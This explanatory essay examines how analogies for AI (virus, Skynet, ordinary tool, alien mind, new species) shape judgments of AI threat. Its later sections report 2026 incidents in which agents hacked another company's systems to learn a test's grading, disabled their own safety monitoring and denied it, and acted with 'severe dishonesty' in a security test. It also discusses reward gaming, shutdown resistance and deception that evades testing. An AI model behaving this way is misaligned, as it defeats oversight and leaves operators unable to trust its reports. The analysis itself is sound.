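# How mental models and analogies shape judgments about AI threat

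## Mental models, analogies and threat models

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating a letter or writing and testing a computer program. Many researchers expect AI to outdo people at most such work, but they disagree about how dangerous that would be, as do governments and the public. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what kind of thing AI is. Someone who thinks of AI as a program with bugs will expect different problems from someone who thinks of it as a newly arrived species, even if both have read the same test results.

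Three images of AI threat recur in the debate. The first is a malicious program that, like a computer virus, gets into machines and does damage there. The second is an alien mind, which is intelligent but not human-like, so human motives are a poor guide to what it will do. The third is a civilisation that thinks faster than ours, a whole population of minds that could do years of work before people had met to discuss it. The main alternative to these images is the ordinary tool, which does good or harm depending on who uses it.

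### Mental models

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, which the person uses to predict what it will do. Home heating supplies a good example. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, describes interviews in which a researcher, Kempton, found two different models of the thermostat. Some householders took it for a valve: the higher the setting, the harder the furnace works. Others took it for a target, with the furnace running at one constant rate until the room is warm enough, which is how most household systems do work. Kempton then went to thermostat records from real homes. Some families changed the setting twice a day, low for the night and higher for the day. Others kept adjusting it and ran it up to extreme temperatures, which wastes a lot of fuel and makes sense only if the dial is a valve. (The records show what people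 did and not what they believed, so the link to the two models is an inference, though a good one.)

Mental models often grow out of analogies. Householders with the valve model compared the furnace to a gas pedal or a tap. Gentner also reports a study of electric circuits in which some people pictured current as water flowing through a pipe and others as a crowd moving through a hall. People with the water model made better predictions about combinations of batteries, which are easy to think of as pumps, while people with the crowd model did better with resistors, which are easier to think of as gates. Pictures of AI are probably also useful for some predictions and misleading for others. Thinking of a chatbot as a program may work well for predicting when it will crash but badly for predicting how it will respond to flattery.

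People also keep several models of one thing without noticing that they conflict. Novices in another study explained a towel drying in the sun and a puddle evaporating in completely different ways. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) write in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that a general model of "AI" can likewise operate alongside a model of one particular chatbot. Someone who calls AI just a tool one day and worries about a takeover the next may therefore be using two different models, without having changed their mind.

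### Why people reach for analogies

An analogy is a comparison used to apply conclusions about a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. *AI is Like…*, a review from the Institute for Law and AI that collects 55 analogies for AI, defines a metaphor as an implied comparison between unlike things and an analogy as a comparison with some predictive or explanatory effect. But it uses the two words more or less interchangeably because people seem to process both in similar ways.

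The difference still matters sometimes. "AI is an alien" can mean only that AI is strange, or it can be a claim about how AI will behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of attributing human traits to chatbots, repeats a warning that phrases such as "AI thinks" and "alien intelligence" can mislead the public and even scientists. The first phrase makes AI sound human and the second makes it sound as unlike a human as possible, but both imply that AI has a mind when it may be only a tool.

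People can count the injuries caused by cars or medicines, but they can't do that for a technology that does not exist yet or that changes every few months. In a July 2023 podcast interview, transcribed as *Introduction to the Podcast with Jason Crawford*, Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, said that analogies are "all we have to go on", and that people's conclusions therefore depend on temperament, bias, or "which analogies they happen to latch onto". The host objected that machine-learning experiments had already shown some things, such as that a system can exploit a badly specified reward. Crawford agreed, but thought this was not enough to support the big conclusions about AI.

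The host's objection has grown stronger since. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 recent experimental studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation. They judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, but no study earned a high mark for external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the laboratory. People now have evidence about what AI systems do in tests, but they still rely mostly on analogy to judge what those results mean for the world outside.

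### How an analogy yields a conclusion

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) divides analogical reasoning into stages. A person recalls a source case, maps it onto the target, draws inferences from the mapping and, ideally, evaluates them.

The rules for mapping go back to Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, where the main example is the comparison of the atom to the solar system. A reader first pairs the objects: sun with nucleus, planet with electron. If the source has objects $b_i$ and the target has objects $t_i$, the pairing is a map $M: b_i \to t_i$. Attributes, which describe a single object, drop out. The sun is yellow, and nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. Relations, which link two or more objects, go across:

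$$R(b_i, b_j) \to R(t_i, t_j)$$

So "the planet revolves around the sun" becomes "the electron revolves around the nucleus".

Not every relation survives the trip. The sun is both heavier and hotter than a planet, yet readers carry over only "heavier". Gentner's explanation is the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, tied together by higher-order relations such as "causes". Mass belongs to a system with attraction, distance and orbit, in which a change to one forces a change in the others. Temperature plays no part in it. In symbols, a higher-order relation $R'$ travels together with the relations it connects:

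$$R'\big(R_1(b_i,b_j),\,R_2(b_k,b_l)\big) \to R'\big(R_1(t_i,t_j),\,R_2(t_k,t_l)\big)$$

An analogy gets its persuasive force when the target already shows part of a causal chain and the person fills in the rest from the source. Gentner calls the filled-in part a candidate inference. The mapping rules depend only on the form of the relations, not on whether the result is true, so they produce false conclusions as easily as true ones.

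A computer virus spreads damage by copying itself from machine to machine, and each copy contains recognisable code. Defenders can therefore scan for the code, delete it, and patch the flaw that let it in. If an AI system also copies itself across machines, people who compare it to a virus can easily assume that the rest of the comparison holds too, including that the same defences would work.

The comparison with a computer virus depends on autonomous replication, meaning AI that copies itself without human help. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for this as "speculative", the weakest grade on their scale, because the only two studies point in opposite directions. Those studies looked at systems from mid-2025 and earlier, so the rating may already be out of date. If AI systems can replicate, patching still makes sense, since a system that breaks into computers needs flaws to break in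 through. Scanning is less reliable. A scanner could recognise an exact copy of an AI model, which is a large file of numbers, but further training changes those numbers, and an AI system, unlike an ordinary virus, could reason about the scanner. The comparison doesn't help when a company installed the AI system and gave it the passwords, because the system never had to break in.

People have to recall a case before they can reason from it, and they tend to recall cases that look like the current one, whether or not those cases work like it. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a point by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the new scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent used the film, compared with 30 percent when the two shared only the underlying relations. If this holds for AI, people will first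 think of things that talk or run on computers, and will mostly overlook cases that behave like AI but look nothing like it. Experts do somewhat better, since people recall deeper similarities more readily as they learn a field.

### Framing

Framing means presenting the same subject in different words or with different emphasis. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) describes it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, to promote a certain account of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame or what to do about it. Entman's example is American news coverage during the Cold War, which presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, communist rebels as the cause, and support for the other side as the solution.

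An analogy can frame an issue. In one experiment, people who read crime described as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than people who read it described as a "virus". Framing can also work without an analogy. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, which Entman recounts, participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the text described the cautious programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When the text described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent did.

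### Threat models

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by security practitioners, reduces the exercise to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did that well enough. For AI, a threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, by what route, how fast, and what would stop it. This demands more than an image such as "AI is an alien mind", which identifies what might cause harm but not the route, the speed or what would stop it.

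Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of AI risk by their source. In misuse, the adversary is a user who instructs the system to do harm, while in misalignment it is the AI system itself. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated, and structural risks come from incentives and culture, with no single agent at fault. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that in misuse the system may work exactly as its designers intended, so better engineering alone will not remove that danger.

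Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. (DeepMind's definition is narrower and requires that the system knowingly act against the developer's intent.) Some writers expect misalignment to be dangerous even when the unintended aim sounds harmless. They cite instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. For example, a system meant to run a factory and a system meant to prove theorems would both do worse at their tasks if someone switched them off. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Misalignment does not always pose an existential risk, and most of it so far has been a nuisance. Existential risk can also arise without misalignment, since a person could deliberately cause a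 catastrophe using an AI system that follows instructions.

### Four separate judgments

An image of AI might change how likely a person thinks harm is, how bad they think it would be, how they expect it to happen, or what policy they support. People often conflate these four, though any one can easily change without the others.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes several pathways to catastrophe and how severe they could be, but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Uuk and colleagues find the evidence for loss of control weak, but still recommend sustained investment in testing because the harm might be irreversible. They warn that "weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence, not the odds. In the disease problem, the deaths and the cause are the same under both descriptions, yet the wording changed which policy people chose. By contrast, when Pauketat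 and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, people saw more threat from AI but did not change their policy preferences. A finding that an image makes people more worried about AI is therefore of little use until we know whether it changed their judgment of the route, the severity, the likelihood or the right policy.

### One technology, several comparisons

*Four lenses on AI risks* (Crawford, 2023) makes four comparisons and draws a different problem from each. It offers few remedies, but readers can infer some fairly easily from the cases it compares AI to.

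Viewed as software, AI is code with bugs, too complex for anyone to understand fully. Testing finds some of the bugs, and real use reveals the rest. This view supports more testing and gradual release, with special care around power plants and vehicles. Viewed as a complex system, AI is more like the financial system, which can look stable and then collapse with little warning. Testing the parts does not help much because the failure comes from how they interact. Finance relies on reserves to provide slack and trading halts to stop the system.

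Thinking of AI as an agent with its own interests raises what economists call the principal–agent problem. Anyone who delegates work has to worry that the delegate will serve their own ends, like an employee who chases the bonus at the company's expense. Crawford writes that some agents learn to follow the rules and others learn "don't get caught". Testing, the remedy from the software comparison, fails with the second kind of agent because it will pass the tests. Crawford then considers how people restrain one another, through law, reputation and limits on power, and concludes that AI should get no more power than a human would and at least as much scrutiny. One commenter, M. Y. Zuo, asked how that conclusion followed. The question is fair, because courts and gossip restrain people who fear prison and disgrace, and somebody would have to check whether anything similar holds for an AI system.

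The last analogy treats AI as a more advanced culture, like the Western empires, or as a more intelligent species, like humans spreading over the Earth. The good outcome is assimilation or life as well-kept pets, and the bad one is extermination or extinction through neglect. Crawford calls this an extreme version of the principal–agent problem, with the agent far stronger than the principal. Most of the earlier remedies are then unavailable, just as conquered peoples did not hold their conquerors to the law. People can only act beforehand, by making sure the system has the right aims or by not building it.

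Crawford weighs the four differently. In the interview *Introduction to the Podcast with Jason Crawford*, Crawford expected complex-system failures and some principal–agent problems, was much more sceptical of the species comparison, and doubted that the clash of civilisations applies at all. The host wondered whether the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about the danger because Hinton pictures a new species and LeCun pictures software with bugs. Crawford thought analogies were part of the reason, along with temperament and motivated reasoning. That answer leaves open whether people fear AI because they picture a new species, or picture a new species because it suits a fear they already had, and reading essays cannot show which.

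Crawford's four do not include the ordinary tool. A commenter under the essay proposed adding it, arguing that people can use any tool maliciously to enrich themselves at others' expense. If AI is viewed this way, the suspected threat is the user, and the safeguards concern who gets access to AI and what they may do with it.

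## AI as a malicious program or an ordinary tool

People who see AI as software can still disagree about what to guard against. Some distrust the program itself, while others treat it as a tool and distrust the people who use it, sell it or put it in charge of things it can't handle.

### Skynet

The best-known hostile program is Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), it becomes self-aware and launches nuclear missiles at Russia. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) notes that Skynet was used to introduce the subject of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at everything, when Elon Musk talked to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in 2023.

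Agar and Vilaça think the films have skewed how people compare dangers. They extend to threats the idea of charisma, which the sociologist Max Weber applied to leaders whose followers treat them as superhuman. Conservation has the same problem, because the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat. Among extinction threats, Skynet similarly has far more charisma than climate change.

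Agar and Vilaça's argument also depends on a premise from the psychologist Elke Weber, that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one thing leaves less for the rest. People may worry more because they have new evidence, such as a paper showing that a fungus has begun to infect mammals, or because they have watched a good television series about a fungus. Agar and Vilaça suspect that much of the worry about superintelligence is of the second kind, and that it leaves people less worried about climate change, lost jobs and the power that AI consumes.

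Agar and Vilaça's argument shows that Skynet's fame is not evidence that AI is dangerous. It doesn't show that people worry too much, because that would require an estimate of how much worry is right, which Agar and Vilaça say they don't offer. They also accept that a film can push worry in the right direction. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) featured a sudden ice age that climate scientists do not take seriously, but it still drew attention to the real problem of climate change. Their argument doesn't rule out that Skynet is doing the same for AI.

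Agar and Vilaça do give one reason to think today's AI is unlike Skynet. Language models learn from text on the internet, and nobody has posted the American launch codes on Reddit. That is fair for a chatbot, but less so for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, because an agent can go looking for what its training left out. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe hundreds of OpenAI agents that got onto the internet during a test and broke into another company's systems to find out how the test was grading them. (Launch codes are presumably harder to get.)

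### The threat model of a hostile program

The Skynet image implies a fairly complete threat model. In this model, the threat is a program that is malicious because someone wrote it that way or because it has a fault. Within minutes, it hacks into other machines and takes over the systems they run. To stop it, someone has to find and patch the bad code or reach the off switch in time.

The comparison to a malicious program fits AI worst in assuming a culprit who wrote the harm into the code. Nobody writes a modern AI model line by line. The billions of numbers in a language model start out random. Training software repeatedly gives the model some text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. Further training then rewards answers and actions that score well. Programmers write the training software, but an auditor could read every line of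 it and find nothing about harming anyone and little else about how the finished model will behave. A human culprit is still possible, because someone could train a model to be malicious by giving it the right examples.

When an AI system behaves badly, the fault is more likely to lie in the score it was trained to maximize than in malice. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, mentions an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. It got points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle one area forever, hitting the same targets, without finishing the race. The agent did what earned it points, which were a poor measure of winning, so its behavior involved no malice and arguably no bug.

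The idea that the harm would look like a cyberattack has held up much better. The OpenAI agents broke into another company's computers, as a hostile program would. But they did it for a test score, so an investigator who looked for hatred, or for a hacker who had planted the program, would have been looking for the wrong cause.

Engineers can patch the hole an agent escaped through, but they can't patch the tendency that led it to look for one, because no single line of code contains that tendency. They can retrain the model, but this changes a huge number of parameters at once, and they can check the result only in the situations they think of. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not alarmists, call one common use of such training, teaching models to refuse harmful requests, "extremely brittle".

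An off switch works if a company runs the model on its own machines, notices the trouble in time and is willing to disappoint its customers. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's operators panic and try to shut it down, and it responds by launching missiles. People remember Skynet as evil, but in the plot it is defending itself. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown.

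### Malice or competence

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, tend to dislike the evil-robot picture as much as sceptics do. They usually reply that a system can be dangerous without hating anyone or being conscious, if it has a goal that conflicts with what people need and enough capability to achieve it.

*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects two arguments that would have supported its own side. One is that AI systems will resent working without pay and take revenge. This assumes that a machine must have whatever produces resentment in human brains, and there is no reason to assume that. The other is that an AI system will carry on with its task like a runaway lawnmower, never realising that people wanted something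 else. But a system that is good at predicting the world will know what its operators meant. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that this knowledge will make no difference, because training has given the system other goals. People would then die as a side effect, or because they were in the way.

Their main example is chess. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, called the idea of losing to a machine ridiculous. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and it beat him in a match in 1997. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions for moves that led to a win, and some of those moves looked inspired even though it took no pleasure in chess and had no ambition.

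Deep Blue is a good reply to the claim that a machine without feelings must be harmless. It is a weaker argument for catastrophe, because its goal was exactly the one IBM wanted and it could act only on a chessboard. The boat-racing agent had the wrong goal but could do no damage. The alignment argument requires a system with both capability and a wrong goal, as well as a reason why nobody would catch the problem early. The 2026 incidents came closer to meeting these conditions than either game did, since those agents could break into a real company and were pursuing something nobody had asked for, but they were still a long way from threatening anyone's survival.

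The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave the sceptics' answer in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), much of which disputes the goal that the AI is assumed to have. Alignment writers often use the example of a paperclip maximizer, an AI system that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Cegłowski doesn't believe that anything clever enough to discuss Shakespeare would have such a simple aim: "Complex minds are likely to have complex motivations". He says it might write poems about paperclips instead, or do nothing much, like his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who spent his days playing *World of Warcraft*.

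This argument works quite well against the paperclip maximizer. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect strange behaviour to come out of training in complicated ways, so their case doesn't depend on a single simple goal. A mind can also have complicated motives that don't include concern for people. The comparison with a lazy roommate is weak too, because companies now train and sell agents to finish jobs, and a lazy agent would not sell.

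Cegłowski also doubts that intelligence gives a system much power. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier, and an AI system on a server would likewise have to talk people into doing things for it. In 2016 that was a reasonable guess about how AI would work. Agents now have web browsers and passwords. (And cats do end up in carriers, usually because somebody has thumbs and a towel.)

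The better part of the talk is about what the Skynet image leaves out. Before the first atomic test, physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they were right to check. Cegłowski compares people preoccupied with superintelligence to physicists who think so hard about that risk that they forget they are building a bomb. In his analogy, the bomb stands for the harm people will do to one another with AI through surveillance, exploitation and carelessness.

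### AI as normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, presents a worldview in which AI is "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They consider electricity normal too, so the word leaves room for enormous change. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that decides its own future. They use the phrase as a description of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation, which makes it hard to argue with. An agent that escapes its operators' control is evidence against the prediction, but if anything it strengthens the recommendation.

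Their reasoning begins with how slowly technology spreads. When factory owners swapped their steam engines for electric power, they gained little. The gains came once they had rebuilt the factory around the production line and retrained the workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go the same way. They also expect both the benefits and the harms to arrive when somebody puts a system to use, which would leave time to act and many places to do it. They describe the worry about superintelligence as a chain:

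$$\text{capability} \to \text{power} \to \text{loss of control}$$

People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining power by not handing that power over.

The threats that "AI as Normal Technology" puts first are familiar from older technologies. To prevent accidents, it proposes safeguards from other kinds of engineering: giving the system access only to what its task requires, installing circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong, and making its actions reversible. It predicts that companies will take such precautions because carelessness costs money. Among self-driving car firms, Waymo was the most careful and came out ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and its place in the market. The paper acknowledges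 that social media went differently, because social harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate misuse with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A criminal and an honest marketer can both ask an AI model for a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish between them, because the harmful part of the plan is on the criminal's computer. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no one can build a model that is both useful and impossible to misuse. They would put most defences outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. To defend against biological weapons, they would screen orders for the materials.

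The third threat is concentrated power, along with the inequality and surveillance that tend to accompany it. Seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as a potential superintelligence lead to opposite policies on this threat. Someone who fears superintelligence will want a few closely watched organisations to control the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a tool, think this would create the concentration of power they fear. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and would make powerful AI more widely available as part of it. They acknowledge that wider availability could unleash a superintelligence if the people who fear one are right.

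Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their argument against it is based on how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ran red lights or robbed the shop, its owners would take it out of service the same day and would not put it in charge of a factory. This is persuasive for unsophisticated systems, but a system that behaved well during tests and badly afterwards would pass. They recognise this and treat deception as an engineering problem, arguing that engineers can look inside the system and that better AI also helps to detect deception. They may be right, but their answer depends on detection methods keeping up with systems' ability to deceive.

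The word "speculative" can also make a risk sound less serious than it is. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 was estimated to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either 0 or 100 percent, and astronomers found out which through further observation. A speculative risk in this sense can deserve serious attention. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an early reply from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, objects to creating a category of speculative risk and then giving it low priority. It also disputes the claim that people can control AI without aligning it.

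### The argument since then

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide clarifying their safety argument in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology after the essay. They separate their argument about jobs, which rests on slow adoption, from their argument about safety, which rests mainly on control without alignment. They wrote that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also said that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong, since the two worldviews are hard to combine.

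*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Thompson (2026), accepts much of the economic case for seeing AI as an ordinary tool. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American unemployment was below 5 percent and radiologists still had jobs. But Thompson questions whether the old patterns apply to a technology that might improve itself. Cars changed the world, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated a 60 percent chance that AI systems would build their own successors by 2028.

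Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson that May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption therefore offers no protection against misuse, but in their view defence does. Software that finds security flaws far faster than any person has been free for years, and it became a core tool for defenders. Keeping a new model off the market would gain a few months at most, because openly available models soon catch up. They acknowledge that governments have done little to build resilience so far. That weakens their case in practice, since the safeguard they rely on mostly does not exist yet.

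The concession applies to misalignment as well as misuse, because an AI system that escaped its operators' control would not have to wait for slow organisations either. The argument about misalignment therefore depends mainly on whether operators can keep control. The comparison with electricity is little help there, because generators do not try to escape their operators' control.

Narayanan defended the framework again in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), but said it holds "unless and until" some break occurs, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan was not worried about such a break because many limits lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for example, can need ten to fifteen years of clinical trials. This is a good reason not to expect sudden cures, but a weaker reason not to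 expect sudden harm, because breaking into a computer requires no such trials.

In the keynote, Narayanan compared AI to a crane, which does the heavy lifting while a person operates it. The comparison describes both what AI is and how Narayanan thinks people should use it. Some people imagine AI systems that own companies and hire and fire staff, and hope alignment will make this safe. Narayanan thinks such a world would be a disaster for dignity and democracy even if the systems were perfectly aligned, and said that people who accept it as inevitable seem to be "against safety, not for safety". On this version of the view, AI stays a tool only if people insist on it, and companies that sell autonomous agents have a commercial reason not to insist.

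*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, says the original essay is popular mainly because people, including the reply's own author, want it to be true. That may be right, but it doesn't show whether the essay is true, just as the box-office success of films about Skynet doesn't show whether AI will turn malicious. Some people may picture AI as a villain because they enjoy such films, and others may picture it as an ordinary tool, such as a crane, because they find that reassuring.

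### Words for the incidents of 2026

By September 2026, AI agents had gotten around their developers' limits in several incidents, and headlines described the agents as going "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) also rejects the word but maintains that AI still poses risks. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) compares the incidents with a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and concludes that they support it. "Loss of control" is probably the better phrase, since it describes the operators' position without implying anything about the agent's motives.

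The companies had to be more specific, and their descriptions point to different repairs. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Described this way, the agents misunderstood what someone meant. The remedy is the same as for any confusing tool, which is to write clearer instructions and not give the agent access to the monitoring.

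OpenAI also suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, which could be "benign", but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. If persistence is the problem, clearer instructions will not be enough, because the agent may understand the limit and treat it as another obstacle to get around. As with the less capable agent in the boat race, developers would have to change what training rewards, so that an agent scores well for stopping to ask and not for finishing the task regardless of limits.

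Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) describes one of its models' conduct in a government-run security test as "a severe form of dishonesty". Dishonesty implies that the model represented one thing and reported another, so developers can no longer rely on its account of what it did. They need records that the model can't alter, ways to examine what goes on inside it, and tests that it doesn't recognise as tests.

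A single incident can fit all three descriptions. In one of the OpenAI cases, the agent misread an instruction, continued past a safeguard and then falsely denied doing so. Clearer instructions might have prevented the misreading, but the misreading would not explain the denial.

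## AI as an alien mind or a new species

People who picture AI as an alien mind expect it to be clever without wanting what people want, though they do not expect it to hate anyone. Such a system could write a good condolence letter, because it has learned what grieving people like to read, without being sorry that anybody died. People who picture AI as a new species also expect it to be more capable than humans, and think it may end up in charge.

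### Where the images came from

In the 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against imagining AI as a person. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because human brains are much alike, but people get no warning when it fails on another kind of mind. The essay takes an example from old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares return to these covers and guess that the illustrators imagined being the monster, found the woman attractive, and never asked why a giant insect would.

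Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) describes biologists who mistakenly expected predators to have fewer young when food was short, for the good of the group. Michael Wade later tested group selection in the laboratory by breeding from whichever groups of flour beetles stayed smallest. The beetles ate one another's eggs and larvae rather than having fewer young. Like Wade's experiment, AI training selects for a result, regardless of the motive that produces it.

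In a 2014 newspaper article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists asked what people would do if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would reply "call us when you get here" instead of preparing, yet the four thought this was more or less how the world was treating AI. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) adds a comparison with gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans, their cleverer relatives, decide to do. Russell wants engineers to build machines that are uncertain what people want, so that the machines have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off. This remedy has no equivalent in either comparison, because gorillas had no say in the design of humans and people would have had none in the design of the aliens.

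Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, has used a baby chimpanzee as an analogy for AI. An infant chimpanzee may cling to its keeper and play gently, but it grows into an adult strong enough to maul the keeper, and being raised in a house does not make it human. Cotra's best-known version of the worry, in a 2021 essay, uses people instead. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and some want the company for themselves, but all three kinds can do well in the interview.

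In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo turned the species comparison into an explicit argument. He argued that humans control the future of chimpanzees largely because humans are more intelligent, and that people may soon build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. If those systems act on their own in pursuit of large-scale goals that conflict with human ones, they will end up in control. Ngo called this the "second species" argument and spent most of the essay on its premises, which the comparison with chimpanzees does not establish.

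The most widely shared image of AI as an alien mind is a drawing that a Twitter user called Tetraspace made in December 2022. It shows GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, as a shoggoth, a monster with many eyes and tentacles from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. Beside it is the same monster after training on human feedback, with a small smiley face stuck on the front. The monster stands for whatever a model becomes by learning to predict huge amounts of text, and the smiley face stands for the politeness that companies add later. The comparison fits better than many people who share the drawing probably realise, because Lovecraft's shoggoths were made as workers by another species, spoke by imitating their makers, and rebelled.

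### Good manners as evidence

Together, these images form a threat model. A company trains a system by rewarding behaviour it likes, and the system behaves well, but for reasons other than concern for people. Nobody notices, because the tests measure behaviour. The system then becomes more capable, or the company gives it more power, until good behaviour no longer serves its aims. It takes what it needs, and people lose out, just as gorillas lost forest to farmers who had nothing against them. To prevent this, people have to give the system the right motives, or discover that it has the wrong ones, while it is still weak.

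Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much good manners should count. Let $G$ mean that a system has good motives, $O$ that it has some other motives, and $B$ that it behaves well in testing. Then

$$\frac{P(G\mid B)}{P(O\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid G)}{P(B\mid O)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(O)}$$

Suppose a system with good motives always passes the test and one with other motives passes nine times in ten. Someone who was 50 percent confident that a system's motives were good should be only about 53 percent confident after it passes. The baby chimpanzee and the mask are memorable examples of such weak evidence, since both look harmless whether or not harm follows.

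The images are much less help with the last fraction, the odds before any testing. Anyone who draws a monster behind the mask has already decided that those odds are terrible. Whether training really produces alien motives is a question about training, and a drawing can't answer it. The species comparison also assumes that the system wants something that takes a lot of land, energy or power. Humans needed land because they eat. An AI system would need a different reason, and instrumental convergence is the usual candidate. And gorillas never got to test early humans, retrain them or turn them off, so the comparison leaves out every point at which people might step in. (Matthew Barnett, a critic of most AI risk analogies, objects to these images on similar grounds.)

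Carlsmith (2025) doubts that alien motives in AI systems must lead to disaster. *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training gives AI systems a tangle of strange drives, that the world they would like best is worthless by human standards, and that superintelligent systems can take over and will then push very hard for that world. In the essay behind the talk, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith agrees that alien motives would be a serious problem in a system that pursued long-term goals with extreme force, but says that human motives with small flaws would be too. Carlsmith argues that people do not need to build systems like that. This is a good answer to the claim that alien motives guarantee doom, but it is weaker as a forecast, because a company may want an agent that gets more done by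 pursuing long-term goals forcefully.

### Two opposite errors

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes two ways to misjudge an unfamiliar mind. Anthropomorphism is the assumption that a mind that works must be like a human one, as in a story where an AI takes revenge for unpaid work. Mechanomorphism is the assumption that a machine must be rigid and dull inside and so can't do what people do, as in a story where an AI carries on like a runaway lawnmower. *The Matrix* combines the two, because its machines are coldly logical but also feel disgust at human messiness.

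Garry Kasparov made a mechanomorphic mistake when he called losing to a computer ridiculous in a 1989 interview. He also said that a machine would always remain a tool, and asked whether anyone could imagine one writing poetry or conducting the interview. Yudkowsky and Soares think he pictured a chess computer as a human player with parts missing, and expected it to play badly because of what it lacked. They compare this to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

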